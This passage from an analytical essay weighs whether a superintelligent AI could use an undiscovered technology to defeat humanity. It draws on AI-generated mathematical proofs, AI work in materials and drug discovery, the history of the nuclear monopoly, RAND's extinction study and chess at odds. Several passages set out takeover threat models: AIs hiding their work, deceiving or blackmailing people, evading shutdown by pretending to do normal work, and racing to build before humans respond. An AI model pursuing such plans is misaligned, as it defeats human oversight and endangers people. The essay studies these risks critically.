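The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, open since the late 2000s, implies that a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), describes how the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, produced a complete proof on the third day of a run. The proof passed verification in the proof checker Lean, and specialists at Stanford and MIT have since written an explanation for human readers.

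Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that the theorem rules out speedups most researchers already didn't believe in. Human experts had not found a proof, but he thinks they would very likely have done so within some more years.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and volunteers had confirmed that it proved the intended statement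 and run it through several independently written checkers.

Hardly anyone could yet say why the hypothesis was true. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and wrote a 265-page draft guide with the help of AI systems. The guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), reduces the problem to thirteen simpler-looking hypotheses but proves none of them outright. Experts could therefore be certain that the proof worked without understanding it, just as a tenth-century observer could have felt a running air conditioner cool the air without understanding how.

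Alpöge contributed a good deal to the proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises press reports that contrast Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with results that OpenAI's model had produced from a single prompt. The proof is therefore stronger evidence about what an AI can do with an expert than about what it can do alone.

### How new were the ideas?

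Much of this work combines ideas that people already had. The attack on HAWK used an earlier theorem, and PSI says the Aaronson–Ambainis proof builds on the work of several mathematicians. The Stanford specialists told PSI that the proof brought several lines of research together "in a rather magical way". Such combinations can still be valuable discoveries, as Gutenberg's press was.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a much less familiar-looking proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. Her husband Aaronson (2026) quotes her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse*. She found the paper horribly written and its central construction completely new and bizarre, but suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

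AI has also contradicted what many experts expected. The usual way of multiplying two square tables of numbers with $n$ rows takes about $n^3$ steps, and since the 1960s researchers have looked for the smallest exponent that could replace the 3. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident the answer was 2. OpenAI's models proved in October that the exponent is at most 9/4 and in November that it is exactly 9/4. This example fits the argument about superintelligence poorly, because the experts expected a faster method that turned out not to exist.

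AI models have done less well at ordinary research. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. None reached the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

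These results are consistent if the models are much better at producing candidates than at judging them. In mathematics, Lean can check candidate proofs, but no comparable tool exists for deciding whether a research report has found the important point. Some of the gap may also reflect different abilities, because Epoch AI's study used public models, whereas unreleased models produced several of the discoveries above.

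### Counting the failures

A list of successes can't show how often a system succeeds. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

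In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

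A smaller experiment succeeded more often, but its results were more modest. In 2025, mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36, and fell short on the other eight. One of the mathematicians thought an expert in the right area could have obtained any one of the improvements in a few months.

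Nobody chose the 4,000 problems at random, and some of the results are only partial, so the 9% figure isn't the chance that a present-day AI will solve an arbitrary open problem. It may also understate how many of the problems were within reach. Aaronson was surprised that the release didn't include the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which he assumed OpenAI had tried. PSI announced a proof one month later. A failed attempt by one system is thus poor evidence that a later system will fail.

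Some of the successes could also be wrong. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, so someone has to check the rest by reading the arguments.

Even a 9% success rate is enough when failures use only computing time, though it would be too low for human mathematicians, who can't spend their careers on eleven problems to solve one. If each attempt cost $2,000, as in August, and one in eleven succeeded, a solution would cost about $22,000 on average.

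### Materials and molecules

Materials science is a less encouraging example. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make 58 computer-predicted materials, and its researchers reported making 41 of them in 17 days.

Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's evidence in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They thought it had probably made a known compound in about two-thirds of the successful cases. In these cases, the predicted material was an ordered version of the known compound, with each element in its own set of positions in the crystal, whereas in the known compound different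 elements share positions at random.

Microsoft's MatterGen, which Zeni and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, proposes materials to suit a requested property. The researchers asked for a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals and had a laboratory make one of the proposed compounds, which measured 169, reasonably close to the target. But the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued later that year that the compound was a disordered version of the predicted one, that chemists had first reported it in 1972, and that it was in MatterGen's training data.

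Drug researchers have had more success. Krishnan and colleagues (2025), a team led from MIT, used generative AI to design more than 36 million possible antibiotics. They made and tested 24, and seven killed bacteria selectively. Two of these also worked against infections in mice. Making the molecules was a serious obstacle. The team chose 80 promising candidates from one set of designs, but commercial suppliers could make only two.

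The company Chai Discovery reported in 2025 that about 16% of the antibodies designed by its Chai-2 model attached to their intended targets, whereas the rate for earlier computer methods was typically less than 0.1%. The company tested up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets. If the designs had succeeded independently, 20 of them would have produced at least one success for about 97% of the targets, but only half the targets had one. When one design failed, the others for the same target tended to fail too, and related technological routes might also fail together.

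These examples come from 2023 to 2025, so they don't show what the much stronger models of late 2026 could do with materials. The hard part in these cases was the lab work. GNoME could generate millions of structures, but chemists had to make each one and then identify what they had made, and even the identification went wrong.

Devices are easier to discover when simulations of them are accurate. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton used deep learning to design the metal structures on wireless chips, then had the chips made and confirmed that they performed well, as Karahan and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in December 2024. The shapes look almost random, and Sengupta said that people can't really understand them. He warned that the method sometimes proposes designs that don't work. The result is a modest counterpart of Thompson's circuit. The method worked because engineers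 can calculate electromagnetic fields very precisely.

Other designs are too expensive to try. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2025) used a computer search to find 50 designs for gravitational-wave detectors that in simulations outperform the planned next generation. Nobody has built one, and a full-sized detector costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

### What cheap checking makes possible

The mathematical successes have persuaded some proponents that successes in the physical world will follow. In a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky writes that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". He also answers the suspicion that AI companies advertise whichever famous problems happen to be easy for AI. For decades, people had named a proof of the Riemann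 hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and a week before the proof came, forecasters still expected it around 2035.

That is a good reply to the charge of selection. But even when engineers can test a new material, the test is slow. The A-Lab made about 3.4 attempts a day. OpenAI gave its model 4,000 problems, and that many attempts at the A-Lab's rate would take more than three years. A hundred such laboratories could finish in under two weeks if the attempts didn't depend on one another, but an AI would have to acquire the laboratories and avoid attracting attention.

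How much an AI would gain by screening designs in simulation first depends on how often the simulation approves one that doesn't work. Suppose one design in 1,000 works, and a simulation approves 90% of the working designs but also 5% of the others. The chance that an approved design works is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.001}{0.9\times0.001+0.05\times0.999}\approx 1.8\%$$

A laboratory would have to make about 56 approved designs to get one that works. If the simulation wrongly approved only 0.5% of the bad designs, that number would fall to about seven. Lean accepts almost no incorrect proofs, so a proof it accepts needs no further test.

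A powerful search can also make a simulation's errors worse. Thompson's program used any physical effect that raised its score, intended or not. A program searching inside a simulation uses the simulation's mistakes just as readily, so its best-scoring designs may be the ones the simulation gets most wrong. An AI might correct this by testing a few designs, improving the simulation and searching again, though each round takes time.

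The evidence so far supports the Discovery step most strongly for software, cryptography and electronics that engineers can simulate accurately. It gives some support for molecules, where laboratories can test dozens of small designs at once. Support is weakest for large machines with many untested parts, such as Drexler's factories, because designers cannot simulate them reliably and building thousands of failures would be too expensive.

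## Would one new technology be enough to defeat everyone else?

An AI that has discovered a powerful technology has only a design. To defeat humanity with it, the AI has to obtain materials, build a working example, make enough copies, and put them where they will have an effect. It also has to finish before people or other AI systems can stop it, copy the technology, or protect themselves.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon imagines an AI with a brilliant idea for making swarms of drones work together. Somebody still has to build factories and settle thousands of production details, and an army then has to learn to fight with the drones. The people involved want different things and keep some of what they know to themselves. A superintelligence with its own robots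 could avoid many of these conflicts, but it would first have to get them.

Suppose the AI needs a time $T$ to go from the design to a decisive attack. It can hide its work for a time $H$, and once others notice, they need a time $R$ to respond effectively. The AI wins only if

$$T < H + R$$

Suppose the weapon would work but takes three years to build, and the AI can hide it for only two. If governments need six months to respond, the AI loses because they can stop it before the weapon is ready.

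### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from its first test, on July 16, 1945, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on August 29, 1949. This monopoly did not stop Soviet forces from blockading West Berlin in June 1948. According to a history published by OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, James Byrnes had wanted to use the monopoly to make the Soviets "more manageable" shortly before he became secretary of state. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had thought they would need twenty years to catch up.

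One problem was making enough bombs. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that in 1946 the United States had fewer than a dozen uranium and plutonium bomb cores, and that technical trouble threatened to close part of the reactor site that made the plutonium. When President Truman learned the true size of the stockpile in 1947, someone in the room recalled that he "looked grim and gray". Planners thought they needed about 400 bombs, but the country had roughly 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949.

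Delivering the bombs was another problem, because American bombers could reach Moscow only from Britain or somewhere farther east. According to Sandboxx's *Could America Have Taken Over the World After WWII*, the Air Force received a bomber in June 1948 with a 10,000-mile range, but it was unreliable and was not fully operational until 1951.

Meanwhile the Soviets were catching up faster than almost anyone had predicted. Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes American forecasts that ranged from two years to never. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have one "for a long time to come". Groves had some reason for confidence, because he had secretly secured 97% of the world's known uranium. The uranium shortage and their ruined industry slowed the Soviets more than the physics did. Stalin overcame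 the shortages by sacrificing civilian needs, searching Central Asia for uranium and taking industrial equipment from occupied countries. His spies had also obtained important details of the American design.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended when the United States had fewer than half the bombs its planners wanted. This is good evidence that a revolutionary weapon does not automatically bring control of the world. It is weaker evidence that a more ruthless government could not have taken control with the same weapon, because the United States never tried. It sent most of its soldiers home after the war and built bombs more slowly than it could have.

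The United States had the world's largest economy, allies with airfields, and the legal right to build enormous factories, and an AI in hiding would have none of these. But Soviet physicists were about as good as American ones, while humans might be unable to copy a superintelligence's invention at all. In that case $R$ would be much longer than four years, unless another AI helped them. The bomb was also slow to make because it needs a rare form of uranium, or plutonium from a reactor, and another technology might need only common materials.

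Gordin also noticed that many forecasters said "five years" without specifying what would happen then. They could have meant the first reactor, the first test, a large stockpile, or a bomber that could reach America. Predictions that an AI will "have" nanotechnology within a year or two are ambiguous in the same way. The AI could have a correct design long before it had enough machines to fight anyone.

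### Technologies that shorten the process

A technology that copies itself would do much of its own manufacturing. Suppose an AI secretly controls self-copying machines with a thousandth of the world's industrial capacity. They would match the rest of the world after ten doublings, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. That would take ten years if they doubled every year, or ten months if they doubled every month.

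Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, think that industry run by robots could grow at rates like these. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they estimate that its output might double every few years or even every few months. They add that some populations of living things double in days or weeks, which suggests that even faster growth is possible. Something that spreads by itself, as an infection does, also doesn't need anyone to distribute it.

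A self-copying technology used as a weapon still needs energy and raw materials, and it may be hard to aim or to stop. If the AI depends on power stations and the people who run them, a microbe that killed those people too early would shut down the AI.

Very small, cheap weapons would also shorten the process, because a modest factory could make enough of them without attracting attention. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. But the AI would still have to move billions of drones around the world and find their targets, including people indoors.

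Software is cheaper still, since copying it costs almost nothing and the internet delivers it. But its effects may not last. Fearon argues that an AI that disabled a country's military communications would do so only temporarily, and would then need to attack physically or overthrow the government.

A technology can be very powerful and still fail to give an AI control. Estimating the chance that a route to control will succeed from how often science produces very powerful technologies will therefore give too high an answer.

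### Recipes for ruin

The cheapest conceivable weapon would be what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin, a simple way to build a device that destroys the world. In his 2023 notes, he asks readers to set AI aside and imagine questioning an all-knowing oracle. The first question is whether a bright teenager could follow such a recipe with $10,000 and a month's work, without arousing suspicion. If not, he asks for the lowest price at which such a recipe exists. He also asks whether some arrangement of 1,000 protons, neutrons and electrons is easy to make, contains little energy and would destroy the world.

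These are questions about the laws of physics and what people can already do. Nielsen likes the oracle because it separates the Existence step from arguments about how clever an AI could become. He has asked many people these questions and found that their intuitions differ enormously. He is worried because quite a few imaginative scientists with a broad knowledge of technology find such recipes plausible. They know how unlikely fire or superconductivity would have sounded beforehand. Their view is some evidence that such recipes exist, but people who enjoy thinking about surprising technologies may also be more inclined to expect them.

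Nielsen lists four things we might hope for:

- no recipe for ruin exists
- if one exists, superintelligent AIs cannot develop it
- if they can develop it, their safeguards keep people from learning it
- if people learn it, nobody wants to use it and is able to

He strongly doubts all four, but any one of them would protect us, so ruin requires them all to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones above it have failed, the chance of ruin is about 6%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 41%.

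A hostile AI would not need to get past its own safeguards or find a willing human, so only the first two hopes apply to it. But it might have no use for the recipe, because an AI that wants to go on existing would gain nothing by destroying the world. It could threaten to do so, but such threats have a poor record of winning obedience. As Fearon points out, the United States could obliterate North Korea, yet has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

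Critics complain that people who worry about these recipes never describe one convincingly. Nielsen answers that a convincing description would be dangerous, so we should be glad not to see any. He is right that the absence of published recipes tells us little. But he could give the same answer if no recipe existed, so it gives us no reason to believe that one does.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom makes a broader argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far, and it cannot put a ball back.

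His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, we will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first becomes much better at preventing it. He counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, so the hypothesis could be true even if nothing threatened extinction. Today, in his view, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have such varied motives that a few would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves. He describes four ways in which a technology could make such a world vulnerable:

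- *Easy nukes.* Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with ordinary household materials.
- *Safe first strike.* Powerful states can cause devastation and have strong incentives to do it, for example because whoever attacks first will win.
- *Worse global warming.* Very many people each gain by doing something slightly harmful, and the combined harm is devastating.
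- *Surprising strangeness.* A technology has a hidden danger that nobody notices until too late. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not.

Nielsen treats an AI takeover as another example of a vulnerable world. But most of the destructive technologies that Bostrom calls "black balls" would leave nobody in control, so someone could accept his vulnerable world hypothesis and still doubt that any technology would let an AI rule.

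One objection is that centuries of invention have produced no black ball. This shows that black balls are not common, but they may not be very rare. If humanity had drawn 1,000 important inventions, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being black, it would still have had a 37% chance of drawing none. Bostrom thinks we have been lucky, since nobody knew before studying nuclear physics that a nuclear bomb would need materials so hard to make.

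The urn may also be a misleading picture, because how dangerous a technology is can depend on what has already been invented. A new disease that would devastate a country without vaccines might be manageable for one that can make them in weeks. If useful inventions make some dangerous technologies less harmful, faster progress could make us safer, provided the protective inventions arrive first.

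Another objection is that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so it should be enough to watch the few who do. Nielsen replies with the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that recruited more than 10,000 people, many of them educated. In the early 1990s its leaders went from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it, and their chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people. He adds that many people with no wish for destruction want power over others, and might build dangerous things to get it.

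Nielsen thinks the best objection is that societies deal with new dangers as they appear. For example, countries agreed to protect the ozone layer once they understood the threat. He expects this approach to keep working in the short term, but he doubts that institutions could keep up with a superintelligence. A defence may also be harder to find than the weapon.

Bostrom's possible remedies have also attracted criticism. Preventing every individual from using an easy weapon might require watching everybody, and a government able to do that could become a permanent tyranny, a danger Bostrom acknowledges. Nielsen calls all-seeing surveillance "a fraught path", though he suggests people could perhaps watch the authorities too. This objection concerns how we should respond to the possibility that the urn contains a black ball, and leaves open whether it does.

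### RAND's search for a path to extinction

In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that advises on national security, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led it, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by working out in detail how an AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate to cause extinction. They did not consider whether an AI would want to.

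They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear weapons. People are too numerous and spread out for the weapons to kill everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but the AI would also have to find and kill the communities that isolated themselves.

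Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. The team calculated that a quantity of these gases weighing less than the plastic people produce each year could leave the Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although the researchers were unsure how an AI would help to bring it about.

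According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed in any of these ways: the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help it, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintained it had died. He considers it plausible that somebody could create such an AI, perhaps by accident.

The study covers only technologies that people already know about, and Vermeer's article mentions nanotechnology only as something that others worry about. So the study can't show whether an unforeseen technology would be enough. But many such technologies would face obstacles that the study identifies, especially the last of the four requirements. An AI that kills its maintainers needs robots to replace them, whatever weapon it uses.

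Extinction is also a stricter standard than the argument requires. An AI could take control of the world while leaving most people alive, then pursue its other goals without hurry. RAND's finding that some people would survive a nuclear war therefore does not rule out a takeover if the survivors could not resist. RAND also examined the threats mainly one at a time. The Sociable quotes the report's warning that a pathogen would not need to be so lethal if nuclear strikes followed against the remaining population centres.

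### Attack and defence

Jim Mitre, a vice president at RAND, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) that advanced AI might produce a "decisive wonder weapon". Fearon disputes this, arguing that a country with well-protected nuclear forces can deter invasion however advanced its enemy is, because a few surviving weapons could destroy the enemy's cities. An attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at almost the same moment. If the attack has 1,000 essential parts and each works 99.9% of the time, they all work only 37% of the time. Backup systems could improve those odds, but Fearon thinks that even a superintelligence could not know the odds, because it could never rehearse the whole attack.

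He also expects the defender to respond. It could disconnect its weapons from computer networks, add decoys, choose its plans at random, or move submarines into large lakes. Even perfect missile defence would not rule out a nuclear attack, since a country can deliver nuclear weapons without missiles.

Fearon writes about conflicts between states, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems with goals of their own. Deterrence works much less well against such systems, because an AI with copies in data centres around the world has no capital city to threaten, and governments would hesitate to bomb their own territory. Fearon also admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, which is the kind of attack Yudkowsky expects.

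Fearon complains that if people can credit an AI with any ability consistent with physics, the debate becomes a game in which the players invent the rules as they go along. They could then imagine endless threats with no defence against them, and the only rational policy would be to stop all work on AI immediately, by force if necessary. He means this as a reason to reject the premise, but Yudkowsky and Soares would accept much of the conclusion, since they want an international ban on building superintelligence.

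Writers also disagree about whether new technology will favour attack or defence. Fearon guesses that AI will help defenders in ordinary land wars, because better sensors and weapons will make it more dangerous for attackers to cross open ground. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that drones may favour attackers, since a swarm currently costs much less to build than to stop. Both could be right, because an army has to expose itself to hold territory, but a swarm can be sent to kill people without holding any.

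Even a large cost advantage would not guarantee victory. Suppose a weapon costs an AI $1 per person threatened, and protection costs $100 per person. Threatening everyone would cost the AI $8 billion, and protecting everyone would cost humanity $800 billion, less than 1% of the world's yearly output. The greater difficulty is that governments would have to spend the money before the attack, and they cannot buy a specific defence against a technology nobody has thought of.

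Precautions against unknown technologies are more useful if they are general. MacAskill and Moorhouse include technologies that nobody has concretely anticipated among the dangers of rapid progress, but the weapons they discuss in detail are ones people have already described: engineered diseases, drone swarms, larger nuclear arsenals and atomically precise manufacturing. Their measures against disease include stockpiles of protective equipment, ultraviolet light to disinfect indoor air, and systems for detecting new pathogens. These would help against many diseases that nobody has yet designed, though not against a new kind of machine. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly recommend that the United States prepare for rival states by becoming more resilient and better at countering new weapons, instead of relying on winning a race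 to advanced AI.

The speed of progress affects how well any of this works. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years, while people still think and institutions still meet at their usual pace. If the events of the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours and the American nuclear monopoly five months, leaving governments little time to act.

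Defenders may have powerful AI systems of their own, which could discover the same technology or a countermeasure. That would shorten $R$ considerably, but not always by enough, because a defender who designs a vaccine on the day of an attack still has to make billions of doses. This defense also depends on the defenders' AI systems staying on their side.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs might not need superintelligence or exotic technology to defeat humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he imagines an AI that can do any job a person could do remotely from a computer, but no better than a capable human. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. If training it took as much computation as running one copy for 300 million years, the company that trained it could use the same computers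 to run 300 million copies for a year.

Karnofsky estimates that several hundred million copies of the system could run, assuming it arrives around 2036. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the computers they already had.

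Karnofsky compares AIs without bodies to hundreds of millions of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, which he says should worry us. The AIs could pay, deceive or threaten people into helping them, and could operate robots and military equipment remotely. To stop people from switching off their servers, the AIs could have human allies rent buildings and computers for them, or could pretend to be doing their normal work. He expects some warning signs, but notes that revolutions can go from quiet to open fighting very quickly.

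The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the AIs cooperate with one another against humanity. Karnofsky states this as a premise and uses it to answer the objection that many companies and governments will have AIs that balance each other. If a large share of the AIs sided with people, or if the AIs had conflicting goals, their total number would matter much less. The AIs would also depend at first on power stations and chip factories that humans run. In some versions of his story, the AIs do develop new weapons, but only ones that a very large number of good human researchers could develop.

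If Karnofsky is right, the dispute about undiscovered technology matters less than it appears to. Suppose, for illustration, that AIs have a 40% chance of being able to win through numbers and resources, and that an undiscovered technology would give them a 20% chance in the cases where they could not. Their total chance of winning is then 52%, and proving that no such technology exists would lower it by only 12 percentage points. If numbers and resources could never be enough, the same proof would lower their chance from 20% to zero.

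Undiscovered technology would still affect how early the danger begins. Before AIs could win by force of numbers, people would have to build enormous amounts of computing power and probably put AIs in charge of much of the economy and many robots. This would take years, and people would see it happening even if they misunderstood where it was leading. An AI with a cheap and decisive invention could attack while it was still running in a few data centres.

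## How much probability should go to technologies nobody has described?

Nobody can test or estimate the cost of an invention that nobody has thought of, so any estimate of its probability has to rest on indirect evidence. Proponents often start with chess. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov plays better than an ordinary grandmaster, whom he calls Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart by their moves. He would predict that either player would make whichever move looked best to him, so his prediction would be the same for both. His belief does affect his prediction of the result, because he expects Kasparov to win.

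The essay makes the same point with the example of a friend driving to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can confidently predict that they will arrive without being able to predict the turns.

In both examples, the person making the prediction knows much more than that somebody is skilled. The passenger knows that a road leads to the airport. Kasparov and Mr. G start with equal pieces, and both have long records of past results. The Elo rating system turns such records into forecasts. If two players have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, and a draw counts as half a win, then player A's expected score is

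$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A player with a 200-point lead in Elo rating should score about 76%, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%. Nobody can calculate such ratings for a superintelligence and humanity, because the two have never competed.

Skill also can't help a chess player who has only a king left, because a lone king can never deliver checkmate and the player can at best draw. An AI's ability has no bearing on whether a decisive technology is possible, just as a driver's ability has no bearing on whether a road to the airport exists.

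### Playing without a rook

Humanity would have nearly all the factories, armies and power stations at the start of a conflict with a superintelligent AI, so the closest comparison is chess at odds, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces. Leela, a free chess program, has special versions for these games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), it seemed obvious for decades that a master with an extra rook would beat a superhuman program in a slow game.

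In November 2025, Leela played 31 such games without one of its rooks, against opponents who ranged from club players to an international master. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela moved at blitz speed, playing up to 12 games at once on a home computer. It won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. Another chess program scored the humans' moves for accuracy, and nobody who scored below 97% won a game.

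The organisers estimate that a player rated about 2,400 would break even against Leela at rook odds in slow games, and one rated about 2,600 at knight odds. The world's best players are rated around 2,800, so if the Elo formula holds for odds games, they should score about 91% with an extra rook and 76% with an extra knight. Humans therefore need a much larger handicap to beat a superhuman player than experts used to think, but the best humans can still win with it.

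Time matters almost as much as material. Playing without a rook in blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost nine. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates the difference between blitz and slow games at about 600 rating points. In March 2026, it offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, did so, by 20 points to 14. An extra second per move helped the humans a lot. By analogy, people would do much better with years to respond to an AI than with hours.

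Leela also exploits its opponents' weaknesses. A participant in the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* explains that the program plays the trickiest move instead of the strongest, and avoids exchanging pieces. By December 2025 the odds versions had played over a million games, and their developers keep adjusting them. An AI trying to take over the world would have plenty of data about people, but it could not practise the takeover a million times.

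The odds games show that skill can overcome a surprisingly large disadvantage when both sides know all the rules. They provide no evidence about an opponent that can invent new technology, as the argument supposes, because Leela can't invent a new piece. In that respect, chess may understate what the stronger side could do. Nobody knows how large humanity's head start is compared with the disadvantages in those games.

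### Nielsen's persuasion paradoxes

Anyone who wants better evidence than an analogy would naturally ask for an example. In his 2023 notes, Nielsen gives three reasons why it is hard to argue convincingly that superintelligence poses a risk of extinction, and calls them persuasion paradoxes.

One is his point that a convincing description of a recipe for ruin would itself be dangerous. Another is that a strong enough argument would lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. If someone in the early 1940s had proved that nuclear weapons would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build them. Finally, no route that people can describe in detail requires superhuman intelligence.

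The last paradox means that proponents can't show by example what a superintelligence would add. If the route they describe looks workable, a critic can say that it is an ordinary human threat that governments already know how to guard against, and if it looks unworkable, the critic can call it science fiction.

Nielsen says the last paradox is true by definition, but this is too strong, because people can describe plans they could not carry out. Anyone can describe a plan to deceive ten thousand officials at once, with a different story for each, though no human could keep the stories straight. Proponents can therefore give examples that require superhuman speed or coordination. The paradox applies fully only to routes that depend on facts nobody knows, which are the ones at issue here.

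Nielsen thinks we can still make some predictions about a superintelligence, despite what the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called "an opaque wall across the future". A superintelligence will not prove that 2 + 2 = 5. It also probably won't solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary computer can do this for every program.

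Nielsen admits that the paradoxes would hold even if the worry were "total baloney", so they explain why good evidence is scarce but are not evidence for the worry. The lack of a concrete scenario would be stronger evidence against a claim about meteor strikes, because people could understand a detailed meteor scenario and publish it safely.

### Can anyone test the claim?

The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that no list of failures can refute a purely existential statement, such as "there is a technology that would defeat humanity", though one success would prove it. It follows that no list of failures can prove the sceptic's claim that no such technology exists, but a single example would refute it. Popper thought that scientific theories must be open to refutation, so by his standard the sceptic's claim is the more scientific one, although an experiment that refuted it might kill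 the people running it.

This is partly why Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu charge that the case for AI catastrophe is unfalsifiable. A reply appears in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay from MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute. It quotes a listener's account of an interview in which Yudkowsky declined to predict how events would unfold. According to the listener, the interviewer thought human extinction would require every event in a long series to happen, while Yudkowsky thought most courses of events end in extinction, so he could expect it without knowing how it would come about.

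That is a coherent position, and it explains why he makes few predictions about the near future. But people can trust a forecast that Kasparov will win, without predicting his moves, because they have checked many similar forecasts. Nobody has a similar record for AI takeovers. A takeover forecast can leave out the steps, but it needs some evidence that the known facts lead to outcomes of this kind.

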